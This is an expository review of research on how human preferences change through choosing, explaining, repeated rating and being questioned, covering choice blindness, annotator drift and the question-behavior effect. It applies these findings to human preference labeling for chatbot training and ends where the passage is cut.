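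People therefore seem to change how much they like the options while they are still deciding, and much of that change fades within the same session. Someone who compares two chatbot answers side by side may briefly feel a larger difference between them than if she saw each one separately. Comparisons may therefore give a developer an exaggerated picture of how much users will like an answer they see alone.

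There is little evidence about longer periods. Sharot and colleagues contacted their participants again after three years and reported that some changes had lasted. Izuma and Murayama doubted this because participants made the control choices three years after the original ones, so the two sets of choices may have contained different amounts of noise. Sharot and colleagues also reported no significant difference between the experimental and control conditions after three years.

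### Defending a choice one did not make

In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues found another way to separate a choice from the preference behind it. They showed people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph or, sometimes, used a card trick to hand over the rejected one. On some trials, the experimenter also asked people to explain their choice. People noticed the swap immediately only 13% of the time. On most of the other swapped trials, they explained why they preferred a face they had just turned down. Psychologists call the failure to notice choice blindness and the invented explanations confabulation.

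In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (2013), Johansson, Hall and colleagues tested whether people go on to prefer the face they have defended. They repeated the experiment with 40 people and added a second round of choices. Participants chose between 15 pairs of faces and gave reasons for six of the choices. For three of those six, the researchers gave them the photograph they had not chosen. Participants then rated both faces, chose again from all the pairs with no photographs swapped, and finally rated every face on its own.

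People chose the same face the second time in 93.3% of cases when there had been no swap, and in 56.6% after a swap. The effect also appeared in the final ratings, when the faces were no longer in pairs. People rated the face they had originally chosen 1.2 points higher than the rejected one on a ten-point scale if they had received the right photograph, but 0.2 points higher if they had received the wrong one. Most of this reduction came from higher ratings for the face they had first rejected.

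Chen and Risen's objection doesn't apply here because the experimenters, not the participants' preferences, determined which photographs to swap. The figures also include the swaps people noticed. For unnoticed swaps alone, people repeated their original choice only 43.8% of the time. That figure is harder to interpret, since people with weak preferences may be more likely both to miss a swap and to choose differently next time.

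People who received the wrong photograph also spent longer looking at a face they had rejected, and familiarity can increase liking. Johansson and colleagues tested this with another 40 people. Half went through the card trick, and they repeated their choice in 83.3% of unswapped cases and about 62% of swapped ones. The researchers openly gave the other half one photograph from each pair to look at for ten seconds. This group repeated their choice 88.3% of the time when the photograph showed the face they had chosen and 78.3% when it showed the one they had rejected. The researchers concluded that exposure could not explain the effect of the card trick, but it could still account for part of the effect, because the ten-point difference in the exposure group was too large to dismiss in such a small sample.

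People may notice the swaps but be too polite to say so. Johansson and colleagues argued against this, citing a study in which people's pupils widened when they reported a swap but not when they missed one. Wu cites more recent pupil research suggesting that some people notice without saying anything. A polite participant might also choose the wrong face again to keep up the pretense, but she would have to remember to raise its rating later, when it appeared alone in a random sequence.

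These results don't fit easily with the idea that a preference is stored in memory. People who were not tricked repeated their choices reliably, so their preferences seemed firm. Yet among people who were tricked, holding and defending the wrong photograph for a few seconds was enough to reverse many preferences. High test-retest consistency therefore doesn't show that a preference would survive a small intervention.

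### Political opinions a week later

Few people have a prior opinion of a stranger's photograph, so researchers have also tried the method on politics. Before a Swedish general election, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, surveyed voters on issues that divided the left-wing and right-wing coalitions. They secretly altered answers to place participants in the opposite camp, and asked them to explain the altered answers. Participants detected no more than 22% of the changes, and 92% of participants accepted the resulting overall score. Their voting intentions also shifted, though the researchers measured these in the same session. In a related study in the United States, *Depolarizing American voters*, false feedback made voters see themselves as more open to rival candidates, "at least momentarily".

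Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, followed people for longer. In the first of two experiments, 140 participants gave their opinions on political issues, and the researchers secretly moved some of the answers to the other side. They asked one group only to confirm the altered answers and the other to argue for them as well. Participants accepted about half of the altered answers. A week later, their opinions were still shifted toward those answers, and the shift was larger among those who had argued for them.

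Johansson and colleagues could not tell whether people changed their minds because they believed they had chosen a face or because they had explained why. Comparing the two groups helps separate these explanations, and both seem to matter in politics. People who only confirmed a false answer shifted their views somewhat, and giving arguments shifted views further. Strandberg (2020), in *The malleability of political attitudes*, also identifies this kind of reasoning as an important part of the process.

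It is less clear why arguing has this effect. In Zaller and Feldman's terms, a person who has to defend a higher gasoline tax may think of good reasons for it that they would not otherwise have considered, and some of these may still come to mind a week later. But *False Beliefs and Confabulation's Lasting Effects on Political Attitudes* (2021), 1cademy's reading notes on the study, reports that people who gave longer arguments did not shift more. One good argument may be enough, or people may just remember which side they took and repeat it. A week is long enough to forget a survey answer, but people may still remember having defended it. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by asking about a related policy that was not in the survey but that the original arguments also support.

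### Swapped choices in a rating task

Wu (2026) used the method on the kind of task that developers use for RLHF. He recruited 50 people through Prolific, a website for online studies, and had each compare 20 pairs of chatbot answers from Anthropic's public dataset. For half of the comparisons, they then wrote a reason for their choice on a new page that showed only one answer, under the words "You selected this response as the better one." Four times per person, the page showed the answer they had rejected. The page also left out the answer's letter label, so people could spot the swap only by remembering what they had picked.

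Participants missed 91% of the 200 swaps. Wu's confidence interval, from 86% to 94%, is probably too narrow because it treats the trials as independent, but all 18 detections came from 11 people, and the other 39 missed all four of their swaps.

Wu had AI models sort the written reasons according to which answer they described, and then checked the results by hand.

| What the written reason described | Share of swaps | Example |
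|---|---|---|
| The swap itself | 9% | "This is not the answer I selected" |
| The answer the rater had really chosen | 34.5% | A comment on details about Columbus that only that answer contained |
| The answer shown in its place | 21% | "It provides a clear list of steps" |
| Neither one in particular | 35.5% | "Good response. I like it" |

The 21% who described the substituted answer are most like the people who defended the wrong face. One rater had chosen an answer that explained why Lucifer is called the morning star by linking the name to the planet Venus. The page then showed the rejected answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and the rater praised it as "specific and accurate".

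When raters didn't notice a swap, though, 62% of the reasons specific enough to match to one answer described the answer they had actually chosen. Many raters evidently remembered why they had chosen an answer and wrote that down without looking closely at the page. Wu calls this implicit detection, but ordinary inattention would produce the same result. A rater who is paid per task and already knows what to write has little reason to reread an answer.

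Wu presents the result as a challenge to the assumption that raters' preferences are stable, and suggests that people who fail to object to a swap "produce the same corrupted training signal". But the website recorded each rater's choice before it swapped the answers, and in an ordinary rating task nobody swaps them, so the label in the database is the one the rater clicked. Missing a swap shows that a rater remembered her choice poorly or cared little about it. It doesn't show that her original click was wrong, because a person may sensibly prefer one of two answers and forget which a minute later.

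Some of the preferences were probably weak. Wu's raters agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, where chance would give 50%. If the two answers in many pairs were about equally good, people had little reason to remember which one they had picked. Wu did not report whether the human raters missed fewer swaps when one answer was clearly better.

The experiment also can't show whether the swaps changed anyone's preferences, because nobody saw the same pairs again. Wu cites the studies of faces and politics as evidence that choice blindness changes preferences, and leaves repeated measurement of his own raters to future work. A second round, like the one Johansson and colleagues ran, would be simple to add. If raters then picked the answers they had first rejected more often after swaps than after ordinary trials, even a display error could influence later labels.

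In the experiment, the reasons raters wrote after unnoticed swaps did not differ from genuine ones in length or writing time. For developers who use written reasons to check the quality of labels, a fluent explanation is therefore poor evidence that the rater remembers her choice or that the explanation describes what led to it. As Wu points out, professional interfaces often keep both answers on the screen, which would probably make mistakes easier to catch.

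### What happens when people give reasons

Asking people to explain their preferences can affect their judgments even when nobody has tricked them. In 1991, Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler had students taste five strawberry jams that experts at the magazine *Consumer Reports* had ranked from good to bad. Students who just tasted and rated the jams agreed fairly well with the experts, with an average correlation of 0.55. For students who first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, the average correlation was only 0.11.

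Wilson and Schooler's explanation was that people don't fully know what causes their feelings. When people have to give reasons, they list whatever is easy to put into words, and then adopt the opinion those reasons support. A student might talk herself into liking a jam because it is chunky, even though chunkiness had little to do with her enjoyment. A rater who has to explain her ratings may likewise give more weight to headings, length or the number of examples, because these are easier to describe than tact.

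Disagreeing with experts doesn't prove that the students were wrong about their own tastes, so a 1993 study by Wilson and other colleagues measured how satisfied people were with their choices later. Students chose a poster to take home from a selection of art reproductions and humorous pictures. Those who had to think about their reasons first were more likely to take a humorous one. When the researchers telephoned a few weeks later, these students were less satisfied with their posters than those who had chosen without giving reasons. Giving reasons had apparently changed their preferences only temporarily.

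Later researchers found that the effect depends on the task. In 2000, McMackin and Slovic obtained a similar result with advertisements, finding that people judged the ads' appeal less well when they gave reasons. But giving reasons improved people's estimates of unknown quantities, such as the length of a river. Levine, Halberstadt and Goldstone had earlier found that people who gave reasons for their ratings of drawings of faces were less consistent in how they weighed the features. This resembles Zaller and Feldman's finding that discussing an issue first did not make people's survey answers more stable.

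If these results carry over to rating chatbots, asking raters for reasons should help when they check facts or arithmetic, but may do harm when they judge warmth, humor or style. Asking them to justify their choices on every kind of prompt could therefore improve some labels and distort others.

The order of choosing and explaining also matters. Students in the jam and poster experiments thought about their reasons before they gave their ratings or made their choices. If a rater clicks first and explains afterward, her explanation can't affect the label she just gave, unless she can go back and change it. It could still affect her next label, because she may start looking for whatever she praised last time, particularly if she knows she will soon have to write another 10 to 50 words.

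Developers could measure this by asking a random half of their raters for reasons during the first hour, then giving everyone the same new pairs without asking for reasons. If the two groups chose differently, writing reasons would have changed how people judged the new answers. A third group that gave its reasons before choosing would show how much the order matters. Developers could then decide whether to collect written reasons from everyone or only from a separate group of raters whose choices do not go into the training data.

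## What happens to raters over many judgments

A rater who compares two hundred pairs of answers a day makes a thousand judgments in a five-day week, and Friday's may differ from Monday's for several reasons. She may have become surer of what she likes. Each answer may have influenced her verdict on the next. Her idea of a bad answer may have broadened, or she may have started to notice faults she wasn't looking for on Monday. She may also be tired. All of these appear in the data as labels that change over time, but a developer would want to discard a tired rater's last labels and an unpracticed rater's first ones.

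### Answers that settle

Economists who study paired comparisons have found that people become more consistent as they make more of them. Brown and colleagues (2008) saw this when people chose among public goods, private goods and sums of money. Kingsley and Brown (2010) found that people's choices became less random over a series of comparisons, and concluded that people were refining their preferences as they got better at telling the items apart. Hoeffler and Ariely (1999) found that making choices, especially hard ones, made people's preferences more stable.

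A small change to the Bradley–Terry formula shows what this does to preference data:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\left(\frac{v_A - v_B}{s}\right)$$

Here $v_A$ and $v_B$ stand for how much the rater likes each answer, and $s$ for the noise in her choices. If $v_A - v_B = 1$ and $s = 1$, she picks A 73% of the time and would give the same verdict twice 61% of the time. If practice halves $s$, she picks A 88% of the time and would give the same verdict twice 79% of the time, although she likes A no more than before. A developer who fits a reward model to her later labels therefore estimates a gap of 2 between the answers instead of 1. Practiced raters will seem to have stronger preferences than beginners who like the answers just as much.

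Consistent answers could mean that practice has uncovered a preference, as Plott believed, or that people have built on an accidental first answer. Experiments that varied people's early answers give some support to the second explanation. In Ariely and colleagues' experiment with the unpleasant sound, the first offers still affected prices after nine rounds, and Johansson and colleagues found that swapping photographs led people to reverse many of their choices.

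Neither result shows whether a hundred honest comparisons would correct a rater's bad start or entrench it. Comparing two answers involves no price scale on which a rater could start too high or too low. The people who saw swapped photographs had made only one earlier choice from each pair.

### The pull of the previous item

Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, tested whether online workers' labels depended on the item they had just seen. They modeled each label like this:

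$$Y_t = \beta_0 + \beta_1 Y_{t-1} + \beta_2 G_t + \eta$$

$Y_t$ is the worker's label for the current item and $Y_{t-1}$ is their label for the previous one. $G_t$ is the best available estimate of the right answer, taken from experts or the average of many workers, and $\eta$ is random noise. If workers judge each item on its merits, $\beta_1$ is zero. A positive value means that the previous label shifts the current one toward it, and a negative value means a shift away from it.

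When workers rated machine translations on a 100-point scale, their scores were pulled slightly toward the score they had just given. The coefficient was 0.03 for workers who did well on the quality checks and 0.19 for those who failed them. In two tasks with two possible labels, the effect was negative, meaning that workers were less likely to choose the label they had just used. When accurate workers judged which of two events came first, the coefficient was −0.57 in a version of the model for binary labels. With that coefficient, a worker who would give an item a certain label 50% of the time after using the other label would give it 36% of the time after using the same one. People may expect the labels to alternate, as gamblers expect red after a run of black, or one clear case may make the next look weaker by contrast.

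After excluding workers who did poorly, Mathur and colleagues found no reliable effect of one rating on the next when workers rated the emotions in news headlines. Workers rated six other qualities between one "anger" rating and the next, which may have kept the earlier rating from influencing the later one.

Translations that followed a highly rated one scored 0.18 standard deviations higher than those that followed a poorly rated one. Averaging the scores of 15 workers reduced the gap only to 0.12, because they all saw the translations in the same order. Part of this gap may be due to chance, since the comparison doesn't adjust for translation quality. The top and bottom thirds of a set of scores are typically about 2.2 standard deviations apart, so a coefficient of 0.03 implies a gap of only about 0.07.

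Mathur and colleagues recommend showing each worker the items in a separate random order. The previous item still affects each label, but it differs between workers, so the effects average out. Separate orders matter more for training a reward model than for ranking whole systems. A system's average score covers hundreds of outputs in random positions, while a reward model learns from individual outputs, each of which keeps any bias from the item shown before it.

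The pull also weakened with practice among the better workers. Their coefficient fell from 0.044 in the first third of a 100-item task to 0.015 in the last third, perhaps because they were still learning to use the scale at the start. The coefficient did not fall among workers who failed the quality checks.

### Standards that stretch

In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues showed people a long series of dots ranging from blue to purple and asked whether each was blue. For some participants, the share of blue dots fell from half to 6%, and they began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. When threatening faces became rare, people began to see neutral faces as threatening, and when unethical research proposals became rare, they began to reject innocuous ones. The shift occurred even when the researchers warned people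 about it, or told them to resist it and paid them for doing so. *Scientific American* also describes a version in which people's concept of blue contracted when blue dots became more common.

The same thing could happen to raters when a model improves between rounds of labeling. Suppose that in the first round, 40 of every 100 answers are clearly unhelpful and 20 are borderline, and raters reject a quarter of the borderline ones. They label 45 answers unhelpful. In the second round, the model produces only 10 clearly unhelpful answers and the same 20 borderline ones, but raters now reject three-quarters of the borderline ones. They label 25 answers unhelpful, instead of the 15 they would have under their old standard. The share of answers labeled unhelpful therefore falls by 20 percentage points instead of 30.

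Pairwise comparisons should be less affected by shifting standards, because raters judge both answers by the same standard at the same time. But their reasons for choosing one could still change. If factual errors become rare, raters will decide more comparisons by tone or length, even if they care about accuracy as much as before.

Researchers have since disputed both the explanation and the direction of the effect. Levari himself, in a 2022 paper listed on PhilArchive, attributes it to range-frequency effects, which the psychologist Allen Parducci had described in 1965. In Parducci's model, a judgment is a compromise between two ways of placing an item:

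$$J = w R + (1-w) F$$

$R$ is the item's position between the worst and best items in the set, from 0 to 1. $F$ is the share of items worse than it, and $w$ is the weight a person gives to $R$. If $w$ is 0.5, an answer halfway between the worst and the best scores 0.5 when half of the other answers are worse. If the model then improves until only 20% are worse, the same answer's score falls to 0.35. A rater who rejects everything below 0.4 would accept that answer before the improvement and reject it afterward, without changing her cutoff.

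*The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation*, a 2025 conference abstract, reports two experiments that replicated the shift in color judgments. Parducci's model could predict the shift's size and time course. In a further experiment, people judged only how similar the colors looked and did not name them. Their judgments also depended on how common each kind of color was. This suggests that the mix of colors changes how the colors look to people as well as which word they use, so the shift may be more than an instrument effect.

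Some of the widening could also arise because each judgment depends on the one before. Suppose again that a worker gives an ambiguous item a certain label 50% of the time if she gave the previous item the other label, and 36% of the time if she gave it the same one. If she has been using that label for half of the items, she gives it to ambiguous items 43% of the time. If she has been using it for only 6% of items, she gives it to them 49% of the time, so the category widens even though the previous label affects her just as it did before.

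The dispute over direction comes from research on searching for rare things, such as tumors on scans. People usually miss more of these targets when they are rare, because they become less willing to say that they have found one. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) tried to reconcile this with the opposite result for blue dots. According to *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, which cites their work, the difference seems to depend on feedback. When people learn after each item whether they were right, rare targets make them more reluctant to apply the label. *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of skin lesion images, found this reluctance with feedback and a weak, statistically uncertain widening of the category without it. The effect of one block of images also carried over into the next.

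Most preference tasks have no right answer, so raters get no feedback and their categories may widen. But a safety team might mix in test questions with known answers and tell raters when they get one wrong. If harmful answers were rare, those raters could become more reluctant to call anything harmful and could carry that reluctance into their next project. *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* (2025) notes that some findings suggest the effect depends on social context, so its size in a study of colored dots is a poor guide to its size in judgments about harm.

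### Criteria that come from the outputs

People in the dot experiments always answered the same question, but raters of AI outputs often have to decide what the question is. They need criteria to grade outputs, yet they find out what their criteria are by grading. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) call this criteria drift in *Who Validates the Validators?*

Nine software developers tried a tool called EvalGen, which writes automatic checks for a language model's outputs. Most used it to check a model that picked out the names of people, companies and other entities in 100 tweets. They approved a list of criteria, most of which the tool had suggested, and marked outputs good or bad. Two chose to grade some outputs before settling on any criteria, and they also refined their criteria as they graded more.

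Five of the nine developers wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two developers at first failed any output in which even one extracted entity wasn't a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns. Another noticed that the model sometimes kept the hashtag symbol and sometimes wrote "Nike" for "#Nike", and had to decide whether that was acceptable. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," this developer said.

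Shankar and colleagues conclude from this that nobody can fully settle the criteria before looking at outputs. That seems right for the hashtags, since the developer had no earlier view to abandon. The change from "all" to "most" for the proper nouns is more troubling. It may have sensibly corrected a rule that was too strict, but it may also have lowered the standard to what the model could manage, and the grades would look the same either way. A developer who lets criteria follow the outputs could end up with a model that meets its users' standards because its own mistakes had relaxed them.

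One participant twice gave an output a bad grade only to match earlier grades, despite believing it was not bad. Feldman and Lynch would have expected earlier answers to guide later ones, but this participant matched them deliberately. A grader who does this would score well on test-retest consistency even though some of her labels contradict what she thinks.

The study was small, and sessions lasted about an hour. It had no comparison group that thought about the criteria without grading anything, so some of the changes might have come from reflection alone.

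In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) separated the stages more clearly. They interviewed experts and ordinary users in nutrition and mathematics teaching, who wrote criteria after reading only a prompt and again after reading a model's answer. Five language models also wrote criteria at both stages. The criteria changed between the two stages, which confirmed the drift. Experts added criteria in response to errors in the answers, and ordinary users added them in response to gaps.

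The three sources' criteria also became more alike after everyone had seen the answers, because all of them wrote about features of those answers. A developer could easily mistake this for a consensus about what matters. If the answers had been different, people might have agreed on something else. To test this, researchers would have to show different answers to randomly chosen groups, then compare the criteria the groups apply to the same set of answers.

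Designers have begun to build tools on the assumption that people's criteria will change. In *Let Me Clarify*, Holter, Sevastjanova and colleagues (2026) describe a system that turns vague descriptions such as "originality" into measurable properties of a text, asking more questions when a description has more possible meanings. They warn that users may discover what they mean only after seeing their description applied, or may revise their preferences during the process. They also warn that too much guidance can steer people toward particular qualities, the same risk Fischhoff saw in a helpful interviewer.

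Another 2026 paper, *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude et al.), includes a rare measurement of one person's criteria changing during labeling. It examined the phrase "rather than", which has become about seven times as frequent in research papers on language technology since 2019. Two of the researchers read 1,000 uses of the phrase in random order, without knowing the year of each, and marked the ones that annoyed them.

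The first annotator marked almost the same share of the uses from 2026 papers as annoying in both batches (11.5% and 11.6%), but the kind of sentence that annoyed them changed. In the first batch, "we" was the subject of 17% of the annoying sentences and 12% of the acceptable ones. In the second, it was the subject of 41% of the annoying sentences and 13% of the acceptable ones. A developer who checked only the overall rate would have missed this change. The researchers had searched about 640 grammatical patterns, so one such result could be luck, but the same annotator showed a similar link in a later set of sentences. The team had also analyzed the first batch before labeling the second, which may have taught the annotator what to look for.

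This annotator also reported that the phrase became more irritating with each encounter. Repetition often makes people like things more, but the effect weakens and can reverse after many exposures. Zamaraeva and colleagues conjecture that pairwise comparisons can't capture this growing irritation, because a rater may like a phrase in a single answer and choose that answer, while a user who sees the phrase in every answer for a month comes to hate it.

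### Tired raters

Fatigue can look like any of these changes. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) followed three students who labeled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language, as positive, negative or neutral, with two more labels for unclear cases. The students' agreement fell from 0.92 in the first main batch to 0.60 in the seventh, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

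The students also began to repeat the same label in longer runs. The average run grew from between 1.4 and 1.5 tweets during training to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last batches, and the rise was clear for two of the three students. Abdulmumin and colleagues call this autopilot. A student who has stopped thinking may keep clicking "neutral" until something gets her attention.

Runs can also lengthen for innocent reasons. If labels follow one another at random and the share of label $k$ is $p_k$, the average run length is

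$$\frac{1}{1 - \sum_k p_k^2}$$

If three labels are equally common and appear in random order, the average run of identical labels is 1.5 tweets long. If one label rises to 65% and the others fall to 20% and 15%, the average run grows to about 1.9, even for a student who reads every tweet carefully. So the increase in run length points to autopilot only if the mix of labels stayed about the same. A run of negative labels could also reflect a day of bad news in the tweets.

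Neither speed nor tweet length explained the disagreement well. The students sped up from about 20 seconds a tweet to under 9, but mostly early on, while agreement was still high. Long tweets caused barely more disagreement than short ones. The best predictor was the time between the first and last of the three students' labels for a tweet. Agreement was 0.98 when all three labeled it within a minute and 0.65 when their labels were spread over more than a day.

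Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that students working at the same time shared a context and a level of energy, and that coursework later forced them onto different schedules. But three people who reach the same tweet within a minute are probably going through the batch side by side, and they may have talked. If so, the early agreement was too high, and it fell partly because they began to work independently. Each student's standard may also have drifted in a different direction during the days apart. Any of these could lower agreement, so the decline doesn't show that the students were tired.

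Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024), in *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, analyzed labels from 908 Americans who each read up to 50 tweets and said whether each contained hate speech or offensive language. The fiftieth tweet was 2.8 percentage points less likely than the first to be labeled hate speech, and 4.5 points less likely to be labeled offensive. The tweets were in random order, so the later ones should have been no milder than the earlier ones.

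Beck and colleagues lean toward fatigue or boredom as the explanation, mainly because the differences between the five screen layouts they tested didn't fit their other hypotheses. But Levari and colleagues' experiments suggest another explanation. People labeled more than half of the early tweets offensive, which is surely a higher share than most of them see in daily life. If people narrow a category when its members become common, they would grow less willing to call a tweet offensive as they read on, even if they stayed alert. Everyone who labeled a given batch saw it in the same order, so the data can't separate the two explanations.

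### Hidden repeats and random order

The most direct way to separate these processes is to show a rater some of her earlier items again without telling her. The items haven't changed, so any change in their labels comes from her. The pattern of the changes can help identify the cause.

| What has changed | Labels on repeated items | Further check |
|---|---|---|
| Only the material | Stay the same, apart from her usual noise | New items get different labels from old ones |
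| Her level of fatigue | Change in both directions | Consistency returns after a rest |
| Her standard | Change mostly in one direction | The shift survives a rest but may reverse if the old mix of items returns |
| Her criteria | Change for items that share some feature | The overall rate may stay flat |
| Her consistency, through practice | Two late labels match more often than two early ones | The rate of repetition levels off |
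| The item just before | Follow whatever preceded them | The effect averages out if each rater has her own order |

The signs are not perfect. A tired rater who falls back on "acceptable" will also change her labels in one direction, so the developer would have to check her labels again after a day off. Repeated items also fail if the rater recognizes them, particularly if she then copies her old answer to be consistent.

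If each rater sees the items in her own random order, the late items are no better or worse on average than the early ones. A change in how often she uses a label is then evidence that her judging has changed. If a developer instead has each new model's answers labeled as they arrive, it can't separate improvements in the answers from raters becoming stricter.

Zamaraeva and colleagues used both methods. They hid 40 repeats in each of the two batches, so each annotator judged 80. The first annotator gave the same label 76% of the time and the second 84%. Most of the changes were between "legitimate" and "unsure". The first annotator changed three labels to "annoying" and four from it, which suggests noise more than a moving standard. The second changed two to "annoying" and none from it.

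The second annotator's rate nevertheless rose, from 5.6% of the 2026 uses in the first batch to 10.0% in the second, labeled on a different day. The rise over the whole sequence was of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.07). The hidden repeats couldn't show whether the annotator's judgments had shifted between batches, because each repeat was in the same batch as its original. Testing for that would have required repeating some items from the first batch in the second.

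The team kept some uses from 2019 papers in the second batch because Levari and colleagues' results suggested that the mix of items could shift the annotators' standards. The first annotator found none of the 2019 uses annoying in the first batch and four in a hundred in the second, which fits that annotator's impression of becoming more irritated. The widening effect would have produced the opposite change, since annoying uses were probably more common in the second batch.

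The differences between people were much larger than any drift. Ninety-one uses annoyed the first annotator and 66 annoyed the second, but only 19 annoyed both. When raters differ this much, replacing half the team between rounds could change the labels more than months of drift in the same people.

A developer who wants to detect drift will need more repeats than most projects include. Suppose that between two rounds a rater changes 10% of her labels from "acceptable" to "harmful" and 5% in the opposite direction. The developer would need about 240 repeated items to tell that pattern from chance at the usual statistical standard. This adds little work if the items are short, and the same repeats would show how consistent each rater is. But the earliest label available for comparison is the first one she gave, so the repeats can't show what she would have preferred if nobody had asked her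 to rate anything.

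## Trials that compare people who were asked with people who were not

To learn what raters would have preferred if nobody had asked them, researchers can question a random half of a list of people and later compare what the two halves do. The halves start out alike on average, even in unmeasured preferences, so researchers can skip an initial measurement, which would itself be a form of asking.

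These trials also need to measure the outcome without asking participants about it, because a survey at the end would question the comparison group too. Records of purchases, clinic visits or blood donations avoid this problem, but many trials still rely on self-reports.

Psychologists call it the question-behavior effect when asking people about something they might do changes whether they do it. *The impact of asking intention or self-prediction questions on subsequent behaviour* (Wood, Conner and colleagues, 2015) cites a study in which researchers asked some students whether they intended to exercise. Two months later, 26% of them reported exercising, compared with 14% of students who were not asked.

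### How large the effect is

Reviewers put such results on a common scale by dividing the difference between the two groups by the standard deviation of the outcome. When the outcome is a simple yes or no, they can use the odds instead:

$$d = \frac{\sqrt{3}}{\pi}\,\ln\frac{p_1/(1-p_1)}{p_0/(1-p_0)}$$

Here $p_1$ is the share of the questioned group who did the thing and $p_0$ is the share of the other group. For the students, the odds were 0.35 and 0.16, which gives a $d$ of about 0.42.

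That is well above the average. Wood and colleagues pooled 116 published tests of health, shopping, charity and other behavior, and found an average $d$ of 0.24. Rodrigues, O'Brien and French (2015), in *The question-behavior effect*, found an average of only 0.09 across 33 randomized comparisons of health behavior. Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues (2020), in *Asking questions changes health-related behavior*, added ten newer trials to those 33, and the average fell to 0.06.

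The last column of the table converts each average into a share of people, assuming that half would do the thing without being asked about it.

| Review | Comparisons | Average $d$ | Share who would do it after a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wood and colleagues | 116 | 0.24 | 61% |
| The same, corrected for missing studies | 116 plus 18 imputed | 0.15 | 57% |
| Rodrigues and colleagues | 33 | 0.09 | 54% |
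| Miles and colleagues | 43 | 0.06 | 53% |
| Miles and colleagues, preregistered trials only | 6 | −0.02 | 49% |

The reviews differ partly because they cover different studies. In their commentary *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior*, Rodrigues, French and Sniehotta (2016) point out that Wood and colleagues included studies that had not assigned people at random. The two teams also defined "health" differently. Wood and colleagues, for instance, classed blood donation as helping others, and found an average of 0.29 for health alone. When Rodrigues and colleagues sorted their own studies the same way, their figure for health rose from 0.09 to 0.14, which closes only part of the gap.

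In Wood and colleagues' review, the average effect was also larger in laboratories (0.38) than in the field (0.17), and larger for students (0.31) than for other people (0.12). Participants in a laboratory may feel some pressure to act as they have just said they would. The effect was also smaller after longer delays. Wood and colleagues estimated that each doubling of the delay lowered $d$ by roughly 0.035, although this estimate compares different studies and doesn't follow the same people over time.

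Unpublished studies can also make the effect look larger than it is. Suppose questions have no effect at all and many teams run small trials with 50 people in each group. By chance, their results will scatter around zero with a standard error of 0.2, and only those above about 0.39 will look like statistically significant increases. If journals publish only those, a reviewer will find a sizable average effect that doesn't exist. All three reviews found small studies with large results, the usual sign of this problem. Rodrigues and colleagues add that researchers often include such comparisons in larger studies and don't mention them when they find no effect.

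Researchers can guard against this by preregistering a trial, which means publicly recording the plan before collecting data. The six preregistered trials in Miles and colleagues' review included about 59,000 people and showed no effect on average, while the other 37 comparisons averaged 0.09. Miles and colleagues still think the effect is real but small and inconsistent. They note that an effect remained (0.07) when they kept only the trials at low risk of bias, and that the preregistered trials used different questions about different behaviors, with results that varied more than chance would explain. But an average of 0.24 is hard to defend as a prediction for a new trial outside the laboratory.

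### Letters to blood donors

Results can vary a lot even for a single behavior, as the trials on blood donation show. In *Does questionnaire distribution promote blood donation?*, van Dongen, Abraham and colleagues (2013) sent a questionnaire to a random 3,518 of about 7,000 new donors. The two groups did not differ in how many people came to a donation center to give blood over the next six months. A second comparison, between matched samples of almost 6,000 active donors each, also showed no difference.

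Van Dongen and colleagues' trial was probably large enough to detect the effect that Gaston Godin and others had found in a 2008 trial. In that trial, donors gave blood more often after a questionnaire with statements such as "I intend to give blood during the next 6 months". Rodrigues and colleagues put the effect at 0.08 after a year, or about four percentage points if half of the donors would have come anyway. If about half of the donors in Van Dongen's trial came back, the margin of error on the difference between the groups would be a little over two points. Four other health trials with results at 12 months, including a later one by Godin's team, found no effect.

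In field trials like these, researchers usually count everyone to whom they sent a questionnaire, including people who didn't reply. Counting only those who replied would bias the comparison, because people who fill in a form about giving blood are probably already keener donors. But including people who didn't reply dilutes the measured effect. If 60% reply and an unanswered form has no effect, a rise of 3 points in the whole group means a rise of 5 points among those who answered. Field trials with low response rates therefore understate the effect of a question on people who answer it, as raters all do.

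In *Promoting the Return of Lapsed Blood Donors*, Godin, Germain and Conner (2014) randomly assigned 7,000 people who had not given blood for two years to a control group or to one of six groups that each received a different version of a short postal questionnaire. They concluded that questions can bring lapsed donors back as effectively as getting people to plan when and where they will donate. Lapsed donors, unlike new ones, may need only a reminder.

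A reminder doesn't change a person's preference. Rodrigues and colleagues therefore argue that trials should compare a questionnaire with a plain prompt. A Scottish trial of bowel cancer screening came close to this comparison. Almost 40,000 people received a letter announcing the screening, and a random half also received a questionnaire about their intentions and the regret they might feel if they didn't take part. The questions did not detectably increase screening.

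Researchers disagree about why questions sometimes change behavior. One explanation is that a question brings an existing attitude to mind, so people who favor flu shots become more likely to get one and people who dislike them become less likely to. Asking would then bring behavior closer to a preference people already had. Other explanations are that people feel uncomfortable when they don't do what they predicted they would, or that they find it easier to do something they have already imagined doing. Wood and colleagues found little support for any of these. *A meta-analytic synthesis of the question-behavior effect*, by Spangenberg, Kareklas and colleagues, reviewed 104 studies and found some support for each of four kinds of explanation. Even a well-established change in behavior after a question therefore does not by itself show that people's preferences have changed.

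### Customers asked whether they are satisfied

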